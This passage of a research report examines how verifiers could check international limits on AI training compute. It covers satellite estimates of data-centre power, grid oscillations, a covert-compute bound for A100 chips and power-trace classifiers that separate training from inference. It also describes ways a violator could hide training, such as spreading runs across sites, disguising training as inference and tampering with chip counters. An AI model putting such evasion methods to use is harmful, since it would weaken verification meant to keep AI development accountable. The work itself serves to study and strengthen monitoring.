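Few estimates are likely to be so close. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. At sites where Epoch AI had another estimate of power, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on those sites, so the comparison is a weak guide to how it will perform on new ones. Epoch AI's broader analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4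 of the true value 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 130 MW, that range is about 93 to 182 MW.

Larger errors come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 GW, an implausible figure for a building of that size. An operator who wanted to mislead analysts could try to cause the same mistake.

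Other evidence narrows the range. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI compared six estimates based on cooling equipment, chip numbers and direct reports of power capacity. The estimates ran from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Several of them depend on American permit rules and company announcements, so similar evidence would be scarcer in a closed country.

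### Signs that a site is running

Cooling equipment looks much the same from above whether or not the chips are busy, but satellite images can show some signs of activity. Satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan can leave coloured smears in the image. Water vapour from cooling towers and staff cars parked outside can also be visible.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on such traces at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, where it estimates that Huawei's chips use 170 MW. Analysts judged one building operational in June 2025 because it was structurally complete and had smears on some of its fans. In March 2026 they saw vapour above that building but none above a newer one, which still had a crane over it. By May the newer building had turning fans and parked cars.

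The estimated power of the Horinger site almost doubled, from 87 to 170 MW, on 18 August 2026, when an image showed another building in operation. Epoch AI's previous entry for that part of the site was from 12 May, so the new load could have arrived at any time in those fourteen weeks, either all at once or gradually. Seven high-resolution images cover nearly three years at the site, enough to follow construction but far too few to reveal a week of unusual activity.

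Vapour is also an unreliable sign, because it depends on the weather as well as the load. According to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*, the air in nearby Hohhot can cool a data centre directly on more than 200 days a year. A site built to use that air could run at full power for much of the year with its chillers off.

Thermal images measure heat directly. The European Space Agency's *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1* describes a commercial satellite that recorded differences in surface temperature by day and night, with pixels as small as 3.5 metres. At that resolution an analyst can tell a warm bank of chillers from a cold one but cannot pick out small fans. SatVu (2025), the British company that owned the satellite, released an image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, and said it showed which parts were active and which were dormant.

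That claim comes from the vendor, which gave no estimate in megawatts and no comparison with the site's electricity records. SatVu presented the image in December 2025 as near-real-time intelligence. But HotSat-1 had stopped working in December 2023 and its successor was not launched until March 2026, so an image from SatVu's own satellite would have been about two years old. The Rockdale site also belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and analysts cannot tell mining from training by either heat or power draw.

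Heat is more informative at a nuclear reactor than at a data centre, because it is direct evidence of the activity inspectors care about. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) reports that analysts who combined thermal and ordinary images concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably running.

The delay may shrink as more satellites go up. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) describes an image that the second satellite took of a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the first products there. Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* reports plans for ten or more satellites within two to three years.

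### Permits, connections and electricity bills

Records of a data centre often appear before it is built. In the United States, operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list each generator's capacity. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but at the largest AI data centres it is increasingly lower. Utilities and grid operators also announce large new connections. These documents give planned or permitted power, sometimes years ahead, and the plans may change.

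Consumption records would be more useful for explaining a sudden rise, but they are harder to get. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) note in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* that the largest cloud companies rarely disclose their loads because they consider them business-sensitive. Firms that rent out data centre space may not know in detail how much power each tenant's machines draw.

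Some governments require data centre operators to report their energy use. Rules the European Union adopted in 2024 require yearly reports for data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. The EU publishes only totals for groups of sites, so a foreign government could not look up a single building.

Even a site's own annual electricity total would reveal little about a short event. A data centre that draws a steady 65 MW uses about 569 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in a year. Doubling the load for one week adds 11 GWh, or 1.9%, an increase that a hot summer or a few more customers could easily cause. Hourly readings would clearly show the week of doubled load. If the extra load lasted all year, the annual total would reveal it, but that total might not be available until months after the year had ended.

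### Tremors in the power supply

Training could also leave a trace in the grid, because power draw dips each time the chips pause to exchange results. These dips come at a regular rhythm, called the iteration cadence, often about once a second. Ko and Zhu (2025) modelled the effect of such a load on a power grid in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*.

In their model, a training load repeats its cycle between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. The chips compute for 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power then drops by an average of 30%. At a 100 MW site devoted to one run, power would swing by about 30 MW every second or so. In large grids, generators in one region naturally oscillate slightly against those in another. A load that varies at a matching frequency can amplify these oscillations far from the load itself.

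A neighbouring state on the same grid might therefore detect the rhythm from its own territory, with almost no delay. This would be the closest equivalent to a seismometer outside the border, but nobody appears to have shown that it works. Ko and Zhu simulated two simplified North American grids because measurements from the newest data centres were not public. They cite monitoring reports that link AI data centres to real oscillations near one cycle a second, but they aimed to protect the grid and did not test whether an outsider could find a site.

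Finding a data centre from the oscillation it causes in the grid would be difficult, because the oscillation's strength at a distant point depends on the grid's natural frequencies as well as on the size of the load. A strong signal therefore need not mean a large or nearby data centre. Operators also have reason to smooth their power draw, since the swings can damage the grid. A smoother load would produce a weaker signal, so the absence of an oscillation would be poor evidence that nobody was training a model.

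### From megawatts to operations

To work out how much computation an estimated amount of power would support, analysts need to know the total power required per chip. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements in which a server with eight H100 chips, rated by its manufacturer at 10.2 kW, peaked at 8.4 kW, or 1.05 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, such as network hardware. Another 20% for cooling and electrical losses brings the total to about 1.4 kW per chip.

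At 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak of 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, a 100 MW site gives

Chips: 100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000

Speed: 71,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP: 10²⁶ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 3.5 million seconds, or about 41 days

The length of the run depends a good deal on the hardware. By Epoch AI's figures, 100 MW of IT power supports computing capacity equivalent to about 118,000 H100s at Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, but only about 48,000 at Horinger. With the other assumptions unchanged, the same run would take 25 days at Colossus 2 and 61 at Horinger.

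Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. Using it would cut the 41 days to about 20, although whoever drafts the agreement would have to decide whether an 8-bit operation should count the same as a 16-bit one.

These uncertainties multiply, so factors of 1.4 for power, 2.5 for the choice of chip and 2 for the number format combine to a factor of 7. Analysts can usually reduce the uncertainty about chips, because a site's owner and opening date suggest which ones it holds. Epoch AI infers the chips this way when it has no direct information.

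Even if every figure were exact, the calculation would give the site's capacity, not how much of it is used. It assumes that all the chips spend all 41 days on one training run, but they might instead serve customers, run hundreds of small experiments or stand idle. Epoch AI estimates that sites on average draw 60% to 80% of their capacity. For the data centre whose load doubled from 65 to 130 MW, counting cooling units would give 130 MW both before and after the increase if the owner had already installed them all.

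Analysts can still use capacity to rule out violations. By the same arithmetic, a site with 10 MW of H100s would need more than a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP on its own. If an agreement set that limit, analysts could exclude the site for months at a time, provided that it was not working with other sites and that they had identified its chips correctly. They would have to revise such power cut-offs often, because the largest sites are getting more computation from each megawatt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since 2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven.

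### Innocent causes and how to confirm them

Most innocent explanations for a rise or an odd pattern in power would leave some record that the operator or someone else could produce.

| Innocent cause | What an outsider might see | Records that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| More customers | A load that follows the day and the week, without new buildings | Billing records, logs of user requests, rental contracts |
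| Cryptocurrency mining | A high, flat load and steady heat | Income from mining, purchase records for mining machines |
| Commissioning tests | Steps up and down at a newly finished building | Contractors' test schedules, delivery records for servers |
| Hot weather | A modest rise that follows the temperature | Public weather data, cooling logs |
| Grid fault or backup test | A sudden drop, then a recovery | The grid operator's fault log, generator running hours |
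| Another factory on the same line | A load or heat source next to the data centre | Separate meter readings, network maps, production records |

Commissioning tests can mislead observers because engineers often use electric heaters to load a new building's power and cooling systems before the servers arrive. The building then looks busy from orbit and on the grid although it contains no chips.

Faults can change load more, and faster, than any ordinary work. Vercellino and colleagues describe how a power line failed in Virginia in 2024 and automatic switches disconnected data-centre equipment to protect it, taking 1.5 GW of load off the grid within 82 seconds. Someone who saw only the load might not have known why so many machines had stopped at once.

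Weather is the easiest cause to check, because anyone can look up the temperature. Like a cooling fault, it could raise a 65 MW site's power draw by a few megawatts but could not double it.

The operator, or a utility under the same government, holds most of the other records. A verifier would have to judge whether those records were genuine and whether they explained the whole rise in power. A record showing that the site had customers would not be enough unless it also showed how much power they used. If an operator proved that new customers accounted for 40 of the extra 65 MW, the remaining 25 MW would still power about 18,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over five months.

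### AI data centres among the others

Sceptics of remote monitoring argue that satellites cannot distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, which are the majority. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, cites an estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power goes to non-AI work.

Epoch AI's results suggest that this is too pessimistic about large, purpose-built sites. AI chips use more power per square metre than ordinary servers, so they need more cooling for the size of the building. At Horinger, only two of the three zones have cooling on the scale that AI requires. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the huge chillers such sites need are hard to hide.

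But Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, and it can still hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power, but a state hiding a training run could accept a less efficient building. Sites that mix AI with other computing are also hard to assess. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites an estimate that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, exceed 1 GW and that AI accounts for about half of it. Google could change that share somewhat inside the buildings without changing anything visible from above.

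Ownership is also hard to determine. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 221 MW at another site in Inner Mongolia but says only that the chips there "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. American developers' contracts to rent computing power are often secret too.

Analysts also have to find a site before they can study it. Epoch AI usually starts from a news report, a company statement or another database. After the New York Times reported on Amazon's buildings in Mississippi, Epoch AI found them by searching the right county for cleared land and comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres from images alone.

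Epoch AI compared its list of data centres with chip sales and estimates that the list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. If the missing sites use similar chips, they have about 18 GW of IT power in total, and the interval gives a range of 4 to 37 GW. The 100 MW run in the example would use about half a percent of that 18 GW. Most of the missing sites are probably not secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on the largest data centres and on those that opened in 2024 or later. An intelligence agency with its own satellites would presumably find more of them, but nobody has tested the method against an operator who was trying to hide.

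### Training spread over many sites

Dividing a run among several data centres makes each one less conspicuous. Scher and Thiergart consider 100,000 H100s split into twenty clusters of 5,000. Each cluster would need about 6 MW, and roughly 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 MW when they wrote. They suggest that a government willing to break an agreement could easily accept the loss of efficiency, which they put at 30% for illustration. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. If the loss made the run 30% longer, it would take about 38 days.

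Instead of building small sites, the state could add 5,000 chips to each of twenty large ones. The extra 6 MW at each site would fall within the error of an estimate based on cooling equipment.

Companies already train across separate sites. Google used several data centres for its early Gemini models, and Data Center Frontier reports that Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites over hundreds of miles. These sites are enormous, have fast connections and are not hidden. They show that training can span long distances, but not that twenty small, hidden clusters would work as well. Scher and Thiergart based their expectation partly on small academic experiments.

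Spreading a run out also carries risks for the violator. Twenty sites have more employees, suppliers and neighbours who could expose the run than one site does. If each site had an independent 5% chance of being exposed, the chance of at least one exposure would be 64%. Ko and Zhu also found that dispersing data centres can strengthen oscillations at several of a grid's natural frequencies, though their simulations involved much larger loads. If twenty 6 MW clusters all cut their power by 30% at the same moment, total demand would fall by only 36 MW, and clusters on separate grids would not reinforce one another.

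Dispersed training therefore weakens remote monitoring most where the limit is low enough for small clusters to matter. It does less to hide a run that needs several gigawatts, because even if the run were split evenly across twenty sites, each would draw 100 MW or more. Scher and Thiergart would keep watching data centres but rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory onwards.

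## How much hidden computation a power reading leaves possible

Satellite images and grid records give only a rough figure for a data centre's power. A trusted meter on the supply cable would give a nearly exact one, but the operator might still be able to hide some computation. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much for a single Nvidia A100, the chip that preceded the H100. Their covert-compute bound, β, is the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading cannot rule out, divided by what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. With a perfect meter and a confirmed number format, β is 1.16.

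### What one operation costs

Their model, from the first section, is

P = r × F + P₀

where P is the power, r the energy per operation, F the number of operations per second and P₀ the overhead. If a chip draws 350 watts, and the verifier knows only that its overhead is between 60 and 100 watts and that an operation costs between 1 and 2 picojoules, the chip could be performing anything from 125 to 290 trillion operations a second.

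The energy per operation comes mostly from switching transistors. Each switch charges or discharges a small amount of capacitance, at a cost proportional to that capacitance and to the square of the supply voltage. The switching power of a chip is therefore α × C × V² × f, where C is the total capacitance of its circuits, α the share of it that switches on each tick of the clock, V the voltage and f the number of ticks per second. If the chip completes N operations per tick, it performs F = N × f operations a second. Dividing the power by F gives

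r = α × (C ÷ N) × V²

The clock speed cancels out, since a faster chip uses more power but also does more computation. It still matters indirectly, because chips need a higher voltage to run faster.

Kimpson and colleagues split C ÷ N into two factors, one that depends on the number format and one that depends on where the data are stored. This gave them four factors in total, and they estimated how much each could change the energy per operation.

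| Factor | Why it changes the energy per operation | Highest cost ÷ lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Longer numbers need more circuitry for each multiplication | 13.5 |
| Data values | The more bits change from one operation to the next, the more transistors switch | 1.88 |
| Data location | Fetching data from more distant memory switches more circuits | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | Energy grows with the square of the voltage | about 1.5 (assumed) |

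The first three ratios come from an experiment in which the chip multiplied matrices in 60 ways, combining five number formats, two data locations and six kinds of data. The researchers knew exactly how many operations each multiplication took, so they could calculate the energy per operation. The combination that used the most energy took 19.5 picojoules per operation and the one that used the least took 0.786, a ratio of about 25. Multiplying the three ratios gives 26.5, so treating the factors as independent works fairly well.

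The effect of data location is probably small only for work like this. Large matrix multiplications use each number many times after fetching it, which spreads the energy of the fetch over many operations. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect in programs that spend most of their time moving data.

The voltage ratio is an estimate because the researchers could not control the chip's clock on the computing cluster, and the clock stayed within 3% of one speed throughout. They assumed from published work that the voltage can vary by about 10% either way, and (1.1 ÷ 0.9)² is about 1.5.

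Other researchers have found similar effects from data values. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Bhalachandra and colleagues, who ran the same multiplication on an A100 with fixed numbers and then with random ones. The random numbers raised power by 67% and slowed the chip by about 4%, so each operation used about 74% more energy. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) proposes that random inputs use more power because they flip more bits. In 2024 Gregersen and colleagues found differences approaching 40% on an A100 and repeated some of their tests on other chips, including an H100.

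### The energy limit and the capacity limit

To turn these ranges into a bound, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier has a trusted meter and that the declared computation took place. The second assumption is a large concession, because a power reading cannot show whether the energy attributed to the declared work went to something else entirely.

The verifier knows the total energy and the number of declared operations, but not what each of those operations cost. It can object only if the total exceeds the most that an honest operator could have used. The energy available for hidden work is therefore the difference between the highest and lowest amounts that the declared work and the overhead could account for. Dividing this difference by the lowest possible cost of a hidden operation gives the energy limit:

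hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + range of overhead energy] ÷ r_hidden

Let h be the declared work as a share of the chip's capacity. As a fraction of that capacity, the limit becomes

energy limit = s × h + b

where s = (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden, and b is the range of overhead power divided by r_hidden and by the chip's peak speed.

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. At peak speed, the declared work occupies a share h of the time. If the hidden work uses a format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, then

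capacity limit = γ × (1 − h)

The bound at any given h is the smaller of the two limits. More declared work raises the energy limit, because there is more honest consumption whose cost is uncertain. But it lowers the capacity limit, because it leaves less time on the chip. The worst case for the verifier is where the two are equal. Setting s × h + b = γ × (1 − h) gives

h = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ)

β = γ × (s + b) ÷ (s + γ)

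For the main result, the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit integers, which an A100 can process twice as fast, so γ = 2. Declared operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each in the matrix experiment. To estimate r_hidden, the researchers added increasing amounts of extra work to a fixed ten-second period and measured how quickly the energy rose. This gave 0.53 picojoules per additional 8-bit operation, and they used the lower confidence limit of 0.51. That figure is below the 0.786 from the matrix experiment because it excludes the baseline power the chip would have drawn anyway.

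They measured the overhead in five states, from a cold chip with no program loaded to one that had just finished heavy computation. The readings ran from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. Allowing a 5% measurement error at each end widens the range to 41.2 watts. With a peak speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second,

s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14

b = 41.2 watts ÷ (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) = 0.26

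β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) = 1.16

The worst case occurs when the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. The table shows the two limits at other levels.

| Declared use of capacity | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
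| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

A meter is most useful when the operator declares little. If the operator declares that a chip is idle, any hidden work must fit within the uncertainty in its idle power, and the meter lowers the maximum hidden work from 2.00 to 0.26. If the operator declares 42% or more, the energy limit is no longer lower than the limit set by the declaration and the chip's published speed, so the verifier could get the same bound without a meter.

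### More than a whole machine

A value of 1.16 means the hidden work could be 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the declared format over the same period. It can exceed 1 because the declared work leaves 58% of the time free and 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones (0.58 × 2 = 1.16). If an agreement counted two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation, the value for the same hidden work would be 0.58.

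The bound is conservative. The formula uses the chip's published peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach. In measurements by Kimpson and colleagues, 8-bit work ran only 1.25 times as fast as 16-bit work, which lowers β to 0.91. The formula also assumes the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive hidden work, although a real run may not be able to combine all three.

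To test how much of this hidden computation is possible in practice, they compared pairs of runs on a second A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work and used closely matched total energy, but one also did hidden work. With declared use at 10%, 15% and 21.6% of capacity, the runs with hidden work passed the verifier's test while performing 0.19, 0.29 and 0.41 of a machine's worth of undeclared operations. The last figure was about the most they could get past the test, since the highest reading was less than 1% below the alarm threshold.

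The formula allows 0.72 of a machine at 21.6% declared use, and the demonstration hid a little over half of that. Above about 24% declared use, the hidden work no longer fitted into the available time. If no operator could do better, the worst case would be about 0.77. The researchers do not offer this as a bound, because a more skilled operator might write faster programs. They have established that, under their assumptions, the most a meter could miss on this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16 of a machine.

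The result also depends on the hidden work's number format. If the work had to use 16-bit numbers, β would be 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues think this restriction is reasonable for someone secretly training a frontier model, because training one in 8-bit integers is impractical. The assumption would be risky on newer chips, given Epoch AI's view that most frontier training now uses 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

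### What further knowledge would add

A verifier who learns more about the declared work, or can rule out some kinds of hidden work, can use a smaller upper bound on hidden computation. Each row in the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column shows how long 10,000 A100s would need to perform 10²⁵ hidden operations, the second-lowest limit among the treaty proposals in the first section. These times assume a separate meter and declaration for every chip, and count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally.

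| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Time to hide 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's peak speed, with no meter | 2.00 | 19 days |
| The exact energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 32 days |
| What the declared work costs, from re-running it at an observed operating point | 0.34 | 109 days |
| The hidden work resembles the measured transformer blocks | 0.071 | 17 months |
| The idle power is that of a chip already in use | 0.059 | 21 months |

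The verifier reaches a β of 0.34 by repeating the declared work on its own chips, with the same data, and measuring how much energy it takes. This replaces the range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules with a measured value and a small margin for differences between the two sets of hardware. Measurements on three other A100s were within 2 to 3% of the first, so Kimpson and colleagues assumed a margin of 0.05 picojoules, which makes s about 0.10. They have not tested other types of chip. If the verifier's chips came from another manufacturer and the margin were 0.2 picojoules, β would be 0.54.

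Re-running has this effect only if the verifier also knows the operating point (clock speed and voltage) of the operator's chip. Otherwise, the verifier's own measurement may be off by a factor of up to about 1.5 for that chip, much as a yield formula from Nevada was wrong for Kazakhstan. For example, if the declared work might use anywhere from 1.46 to 2.19 picojoules, s is 1.43 and β is 0.99. Kimpson and colleagues also conclude that a verifier with a meter, declarations and re-running but no on-site sensing has a bound near 1.

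They describe three possible ways to learn the clock speed. The chip could report it in a form that the operator cannot falsify, the facility could hold it at a fixed value by policy, or an antenna beside the rack might pick it up from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The voltage could then be calculated from the chip's known relation between clock speed and voltage. No verifier can use any of these methods yet, so 0.34 is a goal for future equipment. Even so, three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare combine re-running declared work with measurements taken outside the chip.

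The next reduction, to 0.071, assumes that the hidden computation does useful work. The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation comes from multiplying zeros, which accomplishes nothing. To measure the energy used by useful work, the researchers ran real text through a transformer block, the repeated unit of a language model, taken from the trained model Pythia-6.9B. Two versions of the block used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation, and the lower confidence limit for the lower figure was 2.53. At 2.53 picojoules per operation, the same unexplained energy could power only a fifth as many operations.

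This reduction, a factor of nearly five, is the largest in the table and the hardest to justify. A treaty could forbid hidden work that uses less energy, but an operator already breaking the treaty would have no reason to comply. Kimpson and colleagues present the result as a case study of two blocks and do not claim that all useful computation uses at least as much energy. The assumption would still help without re-running, because their formula gives about 0.40 when 2.53 replaces 0.51 at the 1.16 stage.

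The final step narrows the range for idle power from 41.2 to 31.3 watts, because a chip that works throughout the period cannot have the overhead of a cold one. This brings β to 0.059. Unlike the assumption about transformer blocks, the assumption that the chip is always working follows from the situation, since the declared and hidden work together keep it busy. A verifier who accepted this assumption but assumed nothing about the hidden work would have a bound of 0.28. Uncertainty about overhead makes up about 70% of both figures. If a trusted device on site could report the overhead directly, β would fall from 0.059 to 0.030.

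Even a weak bound can be enough if the agreement's limit is high. At β = 1.16, hiding 10²⁷ operations, the limit in two of the proposals, would take almost nine years on the 10,000 chips in the example. Most of that assurance comes from knowing the number of chips, since it would still take about five years without a meter.

### What the measurements do not cover

These figures all come from one chip model, running one version of its control software, in one computing cluster. The formulas apply to any chip, but s, b and γ would have to be measured again for each model. They could be higher or lower for later Nvidia chips, or for chips from Google and Huawei.

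The energy readings came from a counter inside the chip, which a verifier could not trust in practice because the operator controls the chip. The counter may also be inaccurate. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for it on the A100, so Kimpson and colleagues borrowed the company's 5% tolerance for much older chips. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested the power sensors in more than 70 Nvidia chips and found that those in the A100 and H100 sample power during only a quarter of the running time. Nobody has documented whether the energy counter has the same gaps. Kimpson and colleagues tried to limit the problem by repeating each operation for about 1.5 seconds, many times the sensor's 0.1-second cycle.

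An external meter would avoid the trust problem but add uncertainty about overhead, because it also measures power used for cooling and lost in the power supply. If this doubled the range of overhead to 82.4 watts, the bound of 0.34 after re-running would rise to about 0.59, while the bound of 1.16 would rise only to about 1.28.

The 1.16 also leaves out most of the effect of voltage, because the clock speed hardly changed during the experiments. An operator who controls the clock can vary energy use over a wider range. Widening the declared range by the assumed factor of 1.5, to between 0.73 and 2.19 picojoules, also gives a bound of about 1.28. The 1.16 is therefore conservative for a single run but doesn't allow enough for voltage.

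There is no equivalent bound yet for a whole data centre. In a second paper, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) expect that verifiers would fit meters at the input to a rack or a facility. Such a meter measures the combined power draw of many chips that share power and cooling, and the operator decides how to divide the declared work and the number formats among them. The times in the table above therefore show only the scale of the problem.

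The bound also uses only the total energy over a period. Real chips cannot change their power or clock speed arbitrarily, so a verifier who studied how power rose and fell might be able to rule out some of the possibilities. The timing of those changes may also reveal what type of work is running, which is a separate question from how much.

### Observers without a meter

An outsider, such as a satellite analyst or a grid operator, knows less than a verifier with an exact meter, a confirmed declaration and a confirmed number format. Any workload that fits what the verifier knows also fits what the outsider knows, so for the same machine the outsider's range of possible hidden computation is at least as wide. The 0.41 from the demonstration still applies as a minimum, but 1.16 no longer applies as a maximum, because it depended on information the outsider lacks.

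An outsider is uncertain about every term in the model. Even an exact reading of a site's total power would not show how much of it reaches the computers. Epoch AI estimates that total power capacity is 20 to 50% higher than the capacity for computing equipment, so the data centre that jumped to 130 MW would have between 87 and 108 MW of computing. The difference could run about 18,000 H100s. Satellite analysts can only estimate the power, and often the type of chip as well. They have no declared workload to re-run and cannot see the number format, which changed the energy per operation on the A100 by more than all the other factors combined.

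If outsiders can identify the chips, they can still use the capacity limit, which depends on published speeds and requires no power reading. For an A100 whose declared work is in 16-bit numbers, that limit is two machines' worth of hidden 8-bit operations. To lower it from two to 0.34, a verifier would need an exact meter, a confirmed declaration, the data to re-run the declared work and a sensor near the chip, all of which require the operator's cooperation or access to the site.

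## Whether a power trace can tell training from inference

Total energy use is a poor guide to the type of work a chip is doing, but a fast meter also records how power use changes from moment to moment. Four studies from 2026 tested whether this pattern can distinguish training from inference. One used counters inside the chip, two used a probe on its power cable, and one simulated a meter on the supply to a whole data centre.

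### Why training has a rhythm

In training, each chip runs the model on its share of a batch of data (the forward pass) and then calculates how every parameter should change to reduce the error (the backward pass). The chips pool these results and update the parameters. No chip can start the next batch until the pooled result arrives, so they all pause together and wait for the slowest one.

These shared pauses cause the dips in a data centre's power draw. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoothing the swings, shows an H100's power falling by 80% almost instantly when the exchange begins. In models of training, iterations usually repeat about once a second, but real jobs can be slower. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs whose power swings repeated at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds.

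Inference has no shared cycle of this kind. A language model writes its answers one word fragment at a time, and the server adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Servers that handle different users also don't need to pause together. If the power draw of N chips rises and falls in step, the total swing is N times that of one chip, but if the chips vary independently, it is only about √N times as large. For 10,000 chips, that means a swing 10,000 times that of one chip if they move in step and about 100 times if they don't. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, also expect smaller fluctuations from inference, because fewer servers work in step.

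At least one utility has recorded a regular workload cycle from the grid side. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, describes a year of fast measurements by Dominion, which supplies the data centres of northern Virginia. The measurements showed a swing that repeated about 0.4 times a second. Engineers first thought it was a grid stability problem and later traced it to the computing workload.

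### Counters inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and scientific computing. They disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

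They then fitted a classifier to labelled examples. It relies on slower patterns in power, memory and data traffic, because one reading a second is too slow to follow a one-second cycle. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time over the whole collection. Its accuracy averaged 97.6% when they fitted it only to honest workloads and tested it on honest workloads left out of the fitting.

The classifier detected every method of disguising training for which it had examples. When one family of disguises at a time was left out of those examples, it still detected an average of 92%. But when the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, detection of unfamiliar disguises ranged from 43% to 87%.

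The classifier also flagged about 3% of the 30-second windows that contained no training. A day has 2,880 windows, so if every flagged window counted as an alarm, a chip never used for training would set off about 88 false alarms a day.

Like the A100's energy counter, these readings come from a chip that the operator controls. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress such counters. Rahman and Tajdari assume tamper-resistant hardware that would prevent this, and they say building it is the next problem to solve. They tested at most eight chips at a time.

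One of their checks supports measuring power from outside the computer. They compared the chip's reported power with readings from a plug-in meter at the wall during 49 workloads on a desktop computer. For ordinary work, the two readings rose and fell together almost watt for watt. But some of the disguised runs used a lot of extra power elsewhere in the computer, which showed up at the wall but not in the chip's counters.

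### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200, the successor to the H100. The sensor detects the current's magnetic field and needs no access to the chip's software. It took ten million samples a second in five-second recordings.

The dataset contains 930 recordings of undisguised work. Seventeen openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, ran inference and three kinds of training ten times each. The other 250 recordings covered 25 conditions without AI, including an idle chip. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

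The clearest sign of training was a brief, deep dip in power at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's parameters. The update mostly moves data to and from memory and involves little arithmetic, so it draws less power. Inference doesn't update parameters, so it lacks this dip. The dip occurs on a single chip, so it is distinct from the cadence of a large cluster, which comes from chips waiting for one another.

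Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises and 48% to 88% for the fourth. A separate rule that searched for the dip raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

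The 97% figure applies to a collection in which more than half of the recordings were of training. If only one window in 1,000 contained training, the same 3% error rate would produce about 30 false alarms for every correct detection. The study also used only one chip, so it could not show whether the classifier would work as well on others.

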